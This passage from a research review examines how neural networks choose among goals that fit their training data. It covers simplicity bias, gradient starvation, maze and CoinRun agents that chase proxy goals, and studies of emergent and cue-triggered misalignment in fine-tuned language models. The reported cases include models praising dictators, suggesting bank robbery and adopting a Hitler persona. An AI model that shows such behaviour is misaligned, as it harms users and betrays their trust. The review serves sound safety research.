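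*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more favourable result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a network of width w and depth d can approximate the target closely enough. If we draw the weights of a larger network, with width W and depth D, at random from those that fit n training examples, its error rate is at most wdWD/n, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If the small network is 5 units wide and 2 layers deep and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep, wdWD is 100,000, although the large network has about nine million weights.

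With continuous weights, the settings that copy the small network exactly have zero volume, a problem that does not arise when each weight can take only a few values. Madhow and Wang prove that the copy still works when every weight changes slightly, so the settings that work have positive volume. They also allow some training labels to be wrong. But if a fraction ε is wrong, the bound on the error rate is about Wε, so for a network 1,000 units wide the bound is useful only when far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

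These results don't contradict those of Alexander and colleagues. The bound of Madhow and Wang grows with W, so it guarantees nothing if the width increases while the number of examples stays the same. It also applies only to the error on new inputs from the training distribution, whereas Alexander and colleagues test only on inputs perpendicular to all the training inputs, about which a linear model learns nothing without an inductive bias. Their test is closer to the question about goals, and the two procedures clearly differ on it, since gradient descent can recover the right matrix where sampling in a very wide network does no better than chance.

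### The volume around a trained network

Nobody can train a language model by guess and check. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that random starting weights would land in the region around the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model, where predictions stay almost the same. The chance was about one in 10^360,000,000, which they compare to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

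The volume hypothesis only compares settings that fit the training data with each other, so this number is not evidence against it. A good solution can be extremely improbable and still be far more probable than a bad one. Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and the other with an extra objective that rewarded mistakes on a set of held-out images. By the end of training, the region around the second classifier had the smaller estimated volume, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the total volume of bad solutions also depends on how many such regions there are, which this method does not count. It is also unclear how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

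### Changing the preference for simple functions

Guess and check removes gradient descent and keeps the prior. Mingard and colleagues also ran experiments that kept gradient descent but weakened the prior's preference for simple functions, by drawing the starting weights of tanh networks from a wider distribution. They trained each kind of network from 1,000 random starting points per target. With the strong preference, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target. With the weak preference, training usually found functions more complex than the target, and SGD did not make up for the weaker prior.

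That experiment changed the starting point along with the prior. A second one restricted the functions directly by discarding every solution above a complexity cap. One learner in it had no simplicity bias and picked at random among all the functions that fit the data. Without a cap, it did no better than chance. It made the fewest errors when the cap equalled the target's complexity, and its error rate grew steadily as the cap rose from there. The network with the strong preference for simple functions hardly changed, since it rarely chose very complex ones anyway.

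The unbiased learner does not use gradient descent, so its results show that restricting a learner to simple functions can be enough for generalization when the target is simple. However, setting the cap correctly required knowing the target's complexity, which a real learner would not know. Peleg and Hein also found a large effect when they changed the starting scale without changing the prior. The evidence therefore supports a role for both the prior and the path gradient descent takes, and their relative importance seems to depend on the network and the data.

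### A missing test for goals

Apart from the work on matrix factorization, these experiments measure accuracy on new examples from the training distribution. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a solution generalizes well depends on the test cases as well as the training set. In the earlier example, where the battery is always in the top right corner of the maze, agents that seek the corner and agents that seek the battery both generalize perfectly to more such mazes. Even if nearly all the volume belongs to agents that generalize in this sense, it could be divided between the two goals in any proportion.

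Most of it might belong to the proxy goal. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on a shortcut, and that it will fail under somewhat different conditions even if it passes tests on held-out data. Networks that tend to learn functions simpler than the target, as in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, could be especially prone to learning such shortcuts.

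There is also little reason to expect more data to bring sampling and gradient descent closer together on goals. Pakman and colleagues explain the shrinking gap in accuracy by the way additional examples narrow the range of solutions that fit, but more mazes of the same kind cannot rule out either goal. The two procedures could therefore reach the same test accuracy and still produce agents with different goals.

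A direct test would compare the goals themselves:

1. Draw random weights and keep the agents that reach the battery by a short route in every training maze.
2. Train other agents by gradient descent, starting from weights drawn from the same distribution, until they do equally well in those mazes.
3. Put both groups in mazes where the battery is somewhere else, and record whether each agent goes to the battery, goes to the corner or gets lost.

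If volume alone determines the learned goal, the goals should appear in the same proportions in both groups, apart from chance differences. If the path matters, the proportions should differ between the groups and may also change with the optimizer or the order of the mazes.

Plain guess and check would probably be too slow for this, but the Wang-Landau algorithm could do the sampling if Q were the number of test mazes in which an agent goes to the battery. An image classifier would be easier to start with. The training images could show objects whose colour and shape always indicate the same class, and Q could be the number of test images with conflicting colour and shape that the network classifies by shape. The networks could be as small as those of Pakman and colleagues. A classifier does not pursue a goal, but the experiment would show whether sampling and gradient descent resolve the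 ambiguity in the same way.

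## Experiments with classifiers and agents whose training fits several goals

Many experiments on networks trained by gradient descent have the same form as that proposed test. Two features of the input predict the right answer equally or almost equally well during training, and the researchers then test the network on inputs where the features conflict. Researchers can rarely separate the effect of the prior from that of the training path in such experiments without randomly sampled networks for comparison. But the results do show which features trained networks rely on when more than one fits the training data, and several are directly relevant to the table of predictions.

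### Digits above photographs

For *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a training set of 50,000 images, each with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Images in one class paired a 0 with a car, and images in the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to classify nearly every image, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

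The researchers tested which half of the image a network relied on by shuffling one half at a time among the test images, so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs had almost no effect, even on the networks' confidence. All four standard architectures they tried behaved this way.

Digits look simpler than photographs, but the researchers wanted a precise measure of simplicity, so they used artificial features. In the simplest kind, a single threshold separates the two classes, while a harder kind requires six thresholds because the classes alternate over seven intervals. One dataset combined a noisy single-threshold feature, which is right for 95% of examples, with 49 seven-interval features that are always right. Networks trained without the noisy feature reached 100% test accuracy. Networks trained with it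 relied on it alone and scored about 95%. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they apparently memorized most of the training examples for which the noisy feature was wrong.

That result fits poorly with the simplicity-bias account. Each memorized exception makes the learned rule longer to describe, while a rule based on a seven-interval feature has no exceptions. With enough data, the seven-interval rule should therefore be shorter. The path of gradient descent seems to matter, because the easy feature removes most of the error before the network has learned any of the others.

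The claim that networks ignore the harder feature completely may be too strong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the stacked images and finds networks that do respond to the photographs. The finding relies on treating the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of the networks as their most important features.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), can make a network ignore a useful feature. With the logistic loss, which the maximum-margin results also use, an example has less influence on the gradient as the output for its correct class grows. At an output of 5, its influence is about 1% of what it was at the start of training. If one feature is enough to reach that output, the example then contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature.

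Suppose, for example, that a linear model has two features that always agree with the label, but one, the strong feature, has values three times as large. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent makes the strong feature's weight three times the other's, so the strong feature contributes nine times as much to the output. When the output reaches 5, the strong feature contributes 4.5 and the weak one 0.5. Without the strong feature, the weak one would have contributed all 5. If the two features disagree in a test, the model predicts the label indicated by the strong one with 98% confidence.

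Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define the effect formally in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. In the example, doubling the strong feature's values lowers the weak feature's contribution from 0.5 to 0.14. The paper proves that starvation occurs between two weakly coupled features in a network whose output is approximately linear in its weights.

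They also tested a remedy on coloured digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test. Replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs raised the score to 68.4%. The network still learned the colours, but the new penalty stopped it from becoming very confident based on colour alone. It therefore kept learning from shape, which could then outweigh colour.

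The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test images, which they could not have done for an unforeseen situation. Colour was also the better predictor during training, so a learner with no preference between the features would have relied on it too. A more realistic test used photographs of celebrities, and only 0.85% of the training data showed blond men. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy at recognizing hair colour from 40% to 83% in the worst-performing group, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

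Gradient starvation can protect a network from overfitting by making it ignore weaker features, if the dominant feature remains reliable. To illustrate the harm it can do, Pezeshki and colleagues describe a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows has no further error to correct, so it never learns chess, although the book contains all the information needed to learn it.

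### When the simpler feature wins

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model. A reliable feature of strength β_c always matches the label, and a misleading feature of strength β_s matches it with probability α. The misleading feature dominates if

β_s(2α - 1) > β_c

When the weights start at zero, the two sides are proportional to how fast the features' weights first grow. If the misleading feature matches 90% of the labels, 2α - 1 is 0.8, so it dominates when it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the reliable feature.

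Which rule training favours also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off, like the one in singular learning theory, between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to correct its predictions. If a rule based on shape takes 2,000 more bits to describe than one based on colour but saves 0.2 bits of correction per example, the shape rule needs fewer bits in total beyond 10,000 examples.

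The researchers tested this on coloured digits with a watermark in the last column of pixels. The watermarks predicted the label very well in the training environments, but they were unreliable elsewhere, and using them meant memorizing many patterns. In one version of the task, networks switched from using colour to using shape as the training set grew. In another, they switched from shape to the watermarks, so more data made them less robust.

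To predict the switch, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was useful and added up the networks' extra loss before they learned that feature. They used this sum as the feature's description length. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments.

This is good evidence for the trade-off because simplicity was measured separately from the choice it is meant to explain, unlike in the comparisons of colour and shape discussed earlier. But "simple" here means that the network learns the feature quickly, and learning speed depends on the optimizer as well as the architecture, so the result fits both the simplicity-bias and the implicit-regularization accounts. The switch also requires some training examples where the features disagree, since otherwise the more complex rule fits the training data no better than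 the simpler one.

### The same data under another optimizer

The two accounts differ on what happens when only the optimizer changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared SGD with Muon, an optimizer used to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that the update has about the same size in all its principal directions. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest component of a task first, whereas a simplified version of Muon learns all the components at the same speed.

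In one experiment, researchers used SGD to train one network and Muon to train another on images that each contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also gave the label. They then tested both networks on images where the pixel indicated a different digit. The SGD-trained network relied more on the handwriting, and the Muon-trained network more on the pixel. Making the pixel brighter made it the strongest feature, so the Muon-trained network then recognized the digits better than the SGD-trained one.

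Another task had seven types of input and seven types of output, with the same simple rule linking every pair of types. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. The network trained with SGD learned a shared internal representation and also gave the right answer for the other 35 pairs. The network trained with the simplified version of Muon fit the training pairs perfectly, but it memorized them separately and failed on the others.

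These results count against the prediction that changing the optimizer has little effect. They also qualify the compositionality account. A shared part made correct answers possible on unfamiliar combinations, but whether the network learned that part depended on how it was trained. Both experiments used small networks, and Dragutinović and colleagues don't claim that either optimizer always generalizes better.

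### CoinRun and the cheese maze

In the founding experiments on goal misgeneralization, Langosco, Koch and colleagues applied the same design to agents (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They trained the agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and collecting it was the only source of reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin had some influence on them.

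Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere. The coin's new positions could be far from any in training, so success depended on whether training had separated the coin from the end of the level. This fits the compositionality account, on which distance from the training data matters little if a situation combines familiar parts.

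In the maze experiment, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. They were somewhat surprised that the agents still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going there no longer guaranteed finding the cheese.

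Mini and colleagues studied a similar network, trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a five-by-five region in the corner. In some mazes the network ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and in others it went to the cheese. Neither goal explains its behaviour in every maze, so it fits the simplicity-bias account's prediction of coherent behaviour less well than the CoinRun agents do.

A proxy can also be a means to the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game that rewarded them only for opening chests, which required keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

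### Colour against shape in a thousand agents

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggested that its choices depended more on colour than on shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this comparison. Shrinking each image to 64 by 64 pixels before it reached the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redesigned the objects and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut the time to train an agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. They then trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over ten million episodes.

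Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others chose the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and the mazes they trained in.

The explanation is that a yellow pixel has high values in the red and green channels and a low value in the blue channel, so an agent can find a yellow line using either red or green. An agent that uses the red channel can detect a yellow gem more easily than a green line. One that uses the green channel can detect both, and may then choose the line for its shape. On a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and a green one. This preference explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow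 gem to the red line. The apparent preference for colour or shape therefore depended partly on which channel an agent happened to use.

Rarer differences appeared when the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. One agent navigated skilfully but, unlike any of the others, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines visible in only one channel. This second agent's failure fits the manifold account, under which agents should be incompetent away from the training data, although changing the line colours alters few of a training maze's pixels.

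Variation of this size is compatible with the simplicity-bias account. Rules based on the red and green channels are presumably about equally simple, so random draws from a posterior would also divide roughly evenly between them. A stricter test would require estimating the posterior, for example with the sampling methods described in the previous section.

### Preferences after two stages of training

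In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young varied the training goals systematically. Their agents moved through randomly generated 8×8 mazes, earning a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The goal was one of 12 objects, each with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring).

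The researchers trained one agent on each object for three million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another three million steps on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents, whose mazes also contained a distractor (an object without any reward), brought the total to 298.

For the tests, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 episodes. The coherence result mentioned earlier comes from these tests. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

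Nothing in training required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, so this is good evidence for coherence. It fits the simplicity-bias and compositionality accounts better than the view that behaviour becomes erratic off-distribution. But each frequency is an average over many mazes, so an agent whose choices depended on the layout, like the one Mini and colleagues studied, could still have consistent averages.

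The agents tended to pursue objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest, probably because the walls were also black. The preference for shape is the opposite of the first result with yellow gems, but the images, objects and mazes were all different, so there is little reason to expect the same ranking of features in every agent.

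Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and limited any preference for the new one. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, although here the feature dominates because of earlier training.

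### Latent policy gradients

To predict these preferences from an agent's training history, Brown and Young developed a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of an agent's network with a list w of ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. It works as follows:

1. Represent an object by a list φ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value is v = φ·Sw, where S is a matrix that determines how fast the agent learns to value each feature and how training on one feature affects others.
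2. Turn values into choices. The probability of reaching an object is proportional to e^v, and the probability of reaching nothing is proportional to e^0, which is 1.
3. Simulate the first stage by changing w through gradient ascent. The quantity to increase is the probability of reaching the goal, plus τ times a term that rewards unpredictability and so stops the probability from approaching 1.
4. Start the next stage from the resulting w and repeat the simulation with the new goal.
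5. Use the final w to predict the agent's choices between test objects. Adjust S, τ and the common starting value of w until the predictions fit as well as possible.

The last step fits only 57 numbers, which all the agents share. The simulation has a simple geometric form when the maze contains no distractor. If σ(v) is the probability of reaching the goal, the gradient with respect to w is

(1 - τv) · σ(v)(1 - σ(v)) · Sᵀφ

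where Sᵀ is the matrix S with its rows and columns exchanged. Everything before Sᵀφ is a single number, so w always moves along the direction Sᵀφ. It stops when v = 1/τ. The settings of w that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, and Sᵀφ is perpendicular to it. Training therefore moves w to the nearest point on the hyperplane:

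w_new = w + ((1/τ - v) / |Sᵀφ|²) · Sᵀφ

This is the same kind of movement as in minimum-norm regression. A second goal has its own hyperplane, so the second stage projects w onto it from where the first stage left w. If the directions for the two goals are perpendicular, the order of the stages makes no difference. Goals without a common feature have nearly perpendicular directions, which explains why Brown and Young found strong order effects only for goals that share a feature.

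The table applies the formula using their fitted values of S and τ, but with w starting at zero for simplicity.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 0.47 | 0.97 | -0.05 |
| Red diamonds | 0.80 | -0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

When an agent is trained only on red crosses, about two thirds of the value it assigns to them comes from their shape. If it is trained on red diamonds first, red already has a high value when training on red crosses begins, so the cross shape gains much less value and the agent's preference for diamonds hardly changes. The real agents showed the same pattern.

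Brown and Young measured the model's prediction error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed probabilities match exactly.

| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.3679 |
| Last training stage only | 0.2041 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.1534 |
| Full model | 0.1513 |
| Separate feature values fitted to each agent's choices | 0.1247 |

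The poor performance of the model that uses only the last stage shows that earlier training matters. This is consistent with the simplicity-bias account, because a Bayesian learner would also use the evidence from both stages. Only an effect of the order of the stages would distinguish that account from implicit regularization, and including order provides just 1% of the full model's improvement over equal probabilities.

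The average may understate the effect, since half of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had goals that shared no feature. When the researchers fitted the model to one-stage agents and used it to predict the choices of two-stage agents, order accounted for about 9% of the improvement. Order therefore has a small effect in these mazes, which modestly supports the implicit-regularization account.

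The results also bear on whether values attach to reusable parts. A sum of feature values predicted most choices, including those of agents whose training histories differed from the ones used for fitting. But giving each agent a separate value for every object reduced the error further, to 0.0921, so the agents did not simply add up features. The model with separate values also had many more parameters, so part of its advantage may come from fitting noise.

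### Using rare levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether training can make better use of the few levels where the proxy and intended goals lead to different behaviour. Their guarantee for minimizing the worst shortfall in reward, described earlier, still holds with an imperfect adversary, weakening only in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst levels.

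The tests used three kinds of maze:

- The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner was the proxy goal.
- The cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish.
- The agent used keys to open chests, and the proxy goal was to collect keys. Most levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the levels that separated the goals had 10 keys and 3 chests.

With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents misgeneralized the goal in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the dish mazes, 1% was enough to prevent this, and in CoinRun, 2% was enough. A share of such levels that is safe for one task may therefore not be safe for another.

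The alternative methods store levels where the agent's shortfall seems largest and repeatedly train the agent on them. One of them, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels. Measuring the shortfall in a level requires knowing the highest possible reward there, which the researchers either computed exactly or estimated from the best result so far.

In the corner mazes, all these methods led to the intended goal when 1% of levels separated the goals. ACCEL with exact shortfalls was robust in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. With estimated shortfalls, it did worse than ordinary training in the key mazes. Agents rarely earned a high reward by chance when there were few chests, so the estimates failed to identify the levels where the agents were doing badly. If training never produces a level that separates the goals, the methods have no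 such level to replay, although ACCEL could still succeed if its edits created one.

Replaying rare levels therefore changed which goal these agents learned. The simplicity of the competing goals would not explain this effect on its own.

### From maze agents to large models

Most of these networks started from random weights. A large language model has learned from a huge amount of text before anyone trains it to act, so it may already have concepts for both the intended goal and many proxies. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to use, which would let a network adopt them with less data. These networks' preferences for crosses over colours are therefore weak evidence about which goals will be simple for a pretrained model. The small effect of training order might not hold for large models either, since Brown and Young tested at most two stages of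 equal length, while developers train large models in many stages with different objectives.

The maze agents' possible goals were also limited to objects and places they could see. The agents could not represent their own training or recognize a test, so their behaviour is not evidence about scheming. Developers also could not explain the intended goal to them in words, as they can with a language model. That explanation might resolve an ambiguity that the rewards leave open, or the model might understand it and still pursue something else.

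These experiments are also difficult to repeat at scale. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a preference that appeared in only one of the 512 agents they trained, but retraining a leading language model hundreds of times would be infeasible. They therefore warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold for another that differs only in its random seed.

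## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

Fine-tuning starts from a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, so the inductive bias comes largely from the pretrained weights rather than mainly from the architecture and the spread of the random starting weights. This changes what each of the four accounts predicts.

On the simplicity-bias account, fine-tuning favours changes in behaviour that could be described briefly to someone who already has the pretrained model. "Answer like a reckless adviser" may be a very short description if the model already represents reckless advisers, while "Give reckless advice about medicine but stay careful about everything else" needs an extra condition. The starting point matters even more on the implicit-regularization account. In the regression example, gradient descent kept whatever part of the starting weights the training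 data did not constrain. That part is noise in a network trained from scratch, but in a fine-tuned model it holds nearly everything the model can do.

If the compositionality account is right, pretraining has already built most of the parts the model uses, so fine-tuning mainly changes which ones are active, and researchers can look for them before fine-tuning. The manifold account no longer predicts erratic behaviour far from the fine-tuning data. It predicts that the model will behave there much as it did before fine-tuning.

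### Emergent misalignment and its controls

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not requested and was not warned about. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, in the original study, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had preregistered. The 6% figure is the better guide to how widespread the effect was.

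The most informative control kept the assistant's flawed code but changed the user's requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain the effect.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. For example, when a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

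Any narrow fine-tuning may damage a model's earlier safety training, but this cannot fully explain the resulting misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defends a version of this explanation, in which fine-tuning erodes the internal structures that keep a model aligned. However, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version.

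The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. A grade contains far less information than a written example, so specifying the broad change to a pretrained model must take little information. We would expect this on the simplicity-bias account if the model already represents a suitable character.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

The example with a shared weight s and a code-specific weight c suggested that harmless examples from other subjects would rule out the broad solution and leave the narrow one. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a result between the broad and narrow solutions. The models behaved well on the standard questions but became broadly misaligned when a question contained a cue that resembled the bad training data.

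In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The table shows this and three related experiments.

| Model and training | Cue in the test | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
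|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisoned fish recipes | The sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for educational purposes | A note that the purpose is educational | Near 0% | 7.1% |

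The last row qualifies the original control result. GPT-4.1 still became broadly misaligned despite the educational purpose, but only on questions that mentioned such a purpose. GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed at about 0.3% even on those questions, so the original result largely holds for the model in which Betley and colleagues found it.

Betley's group has also studied what it calls weird generalization, in which a model infers a whole character from scattered details. Dubiński and colleagues describe one experiment in which the group trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for answers in a distinctive format. When a test question asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard misalignment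 questions were misaligned. When the question didn't ask for it, the model behaved normally.

A liking for Wagner is harmless, so this misbehaviour can hardly come from copying bad answers. The result suggests that the model combined the details into a persona (a character or kind of author that it can represent and act as) and filled in the rest from pretraining.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the odd behaviour unsurprising. Their instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In seven of ten training runs, the model almost never called itself Hitler when tested without such an instruction, but did so nearly every time when tested with it. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. A second inoculation prompt worked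 much better, and results varied greatly between random seeds, so it is hard to predict which cues will matter for a given model.

### Inference or side effect

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for why fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behavior on other tasks. One is the inference account, in which the model treats the fine-tuning data as evidence about who wrote them. A person who gives customers insecure code without telling them is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and the model's representation of the author affects its answers on every subject. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offers a similar rule of thumb, which is to ask what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

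Suppose the model initially gives a careful author 1,000 times the probability of a reckless one, and a reckless author is twice as likely as a careful one to write each flawed answer. Ten examples then make the two authors about equally probable, and 20 make the reckless one about 1,000 times more probable. If the user had asked for flawed code for a course, a careful author would have supplied it too, so the examples would not change the odds.

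By this calculation, 6,000 examples should leave no doubt about the author, yet most of the fine-tuned models' answers are harmless. This could be because reckless people also give ordinary answers to ordinary questions. The model might also infer a narrower trait, such as recklessness only about code or only in certain contexts, as the experiments with cues suggest.

On the accumulation account, small side effects of training add up until the model misbehaves broadly, and the data are not evidence of anything beyond the task. Each training step improves the narrow behaviour, but some of the weights it changes also affect unrelated behaviour. The shared weight s changed because changing it improved the narrow behaviour.

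The inference account is closest to the simplicity-bias account, because it treats training as an approximate Bayesian update on a prior from pretraining. The accumulation account is closer to implicit regularization. Both require an internal structure that affects behaviour on many subjects, so finding one supports the compositionality account but does not show whether inference or accumulation is correct. According to Nadaf, these two accounts make different predictions about whether the link between the narrow task and broad misbehaviour exists before fine-tuning, whether blocking one particular structure prevents the spread, and whether a fixed amount of bad data does more harm when it covers more subjects.

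### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The first step was to look for a persona in the model's activations before any harmful fine-tuning:

1. Generate a response under a neutral instruction.
2. Run the same response through the model twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as carefully cautious.
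3. Subtract one set of activations from the other. The words are identical, so the difference reflects who is supposed to be speaking.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of descriptions and keep the four directions that account for most of the differences.

The result is a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. Nadaf extracted one for each of four subjects, and they overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would. Subspaces for writing style, extracted the same way, overlapped even more, so the overlap alone does not show that the structure is special. But about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the style subspace.

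Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrowly bad data while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the share at 27.5%. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction that represents the model's usual role as an assistant, but the result was the same when Nadaf left that direction in place.

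In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. As the amount added increased, misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Nadaf had identified the subspace before fine-tuning, and both removing and adding it changed behaviour on questions unrelated to the training data. This is good causal evidence for the compositionality account, although Nadaf did not use the subspace to predict which questions the misbehaviour would spread to.

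However, the removal experiment also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The intervention may have stopped the model from representing any bad character, rather than preventing a narrow lesson from spreading. Some of the fall follows automatically from better alignment ratings, because the score is calculated from the same ratings as the main result. Nadaf did not run the tests that could separate these possibilities.

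Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. Preventing the weights from changing along the subspace during fine-tuning had no effect on misalignment. The subspace therefore seems necessary for the disposition to form, but training can store the change elsewhere in the weights.

Nadaf's results rule out one version of the inference account, in which a persona is easy to change because the pretrained loss is unusually flat in that direction, like the degenerate minima of singular learning theory. Along the persona directions, the loss rises with the distance to the power 2.001, as at an ordinary minimum, and is about seven times as steeply curved as in a random subspace. The same method correctly recovered an exponent of 4 in an artificial degenerate case.

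### How far Nadaf's results favour inference

Nadaf concludes that the evidence favours inference, with a large contribution from unrelated drift. The drift is visible in the first training step. With the same flawed code, this step raised the relative probability of misaligned answers more when the request did not mention an educational purpose, as the inference account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect shared by both versions of the request. A step on harmless chat raised that probability more than a step on insecure code did.

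The educational control also failed in the models' answers. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version. This is a problem for the inference account, because much of the evidence for it comes from the educational control. Nadaf suggests that misalignment may be too weak in a model of this size for the difference to appear in its answers.

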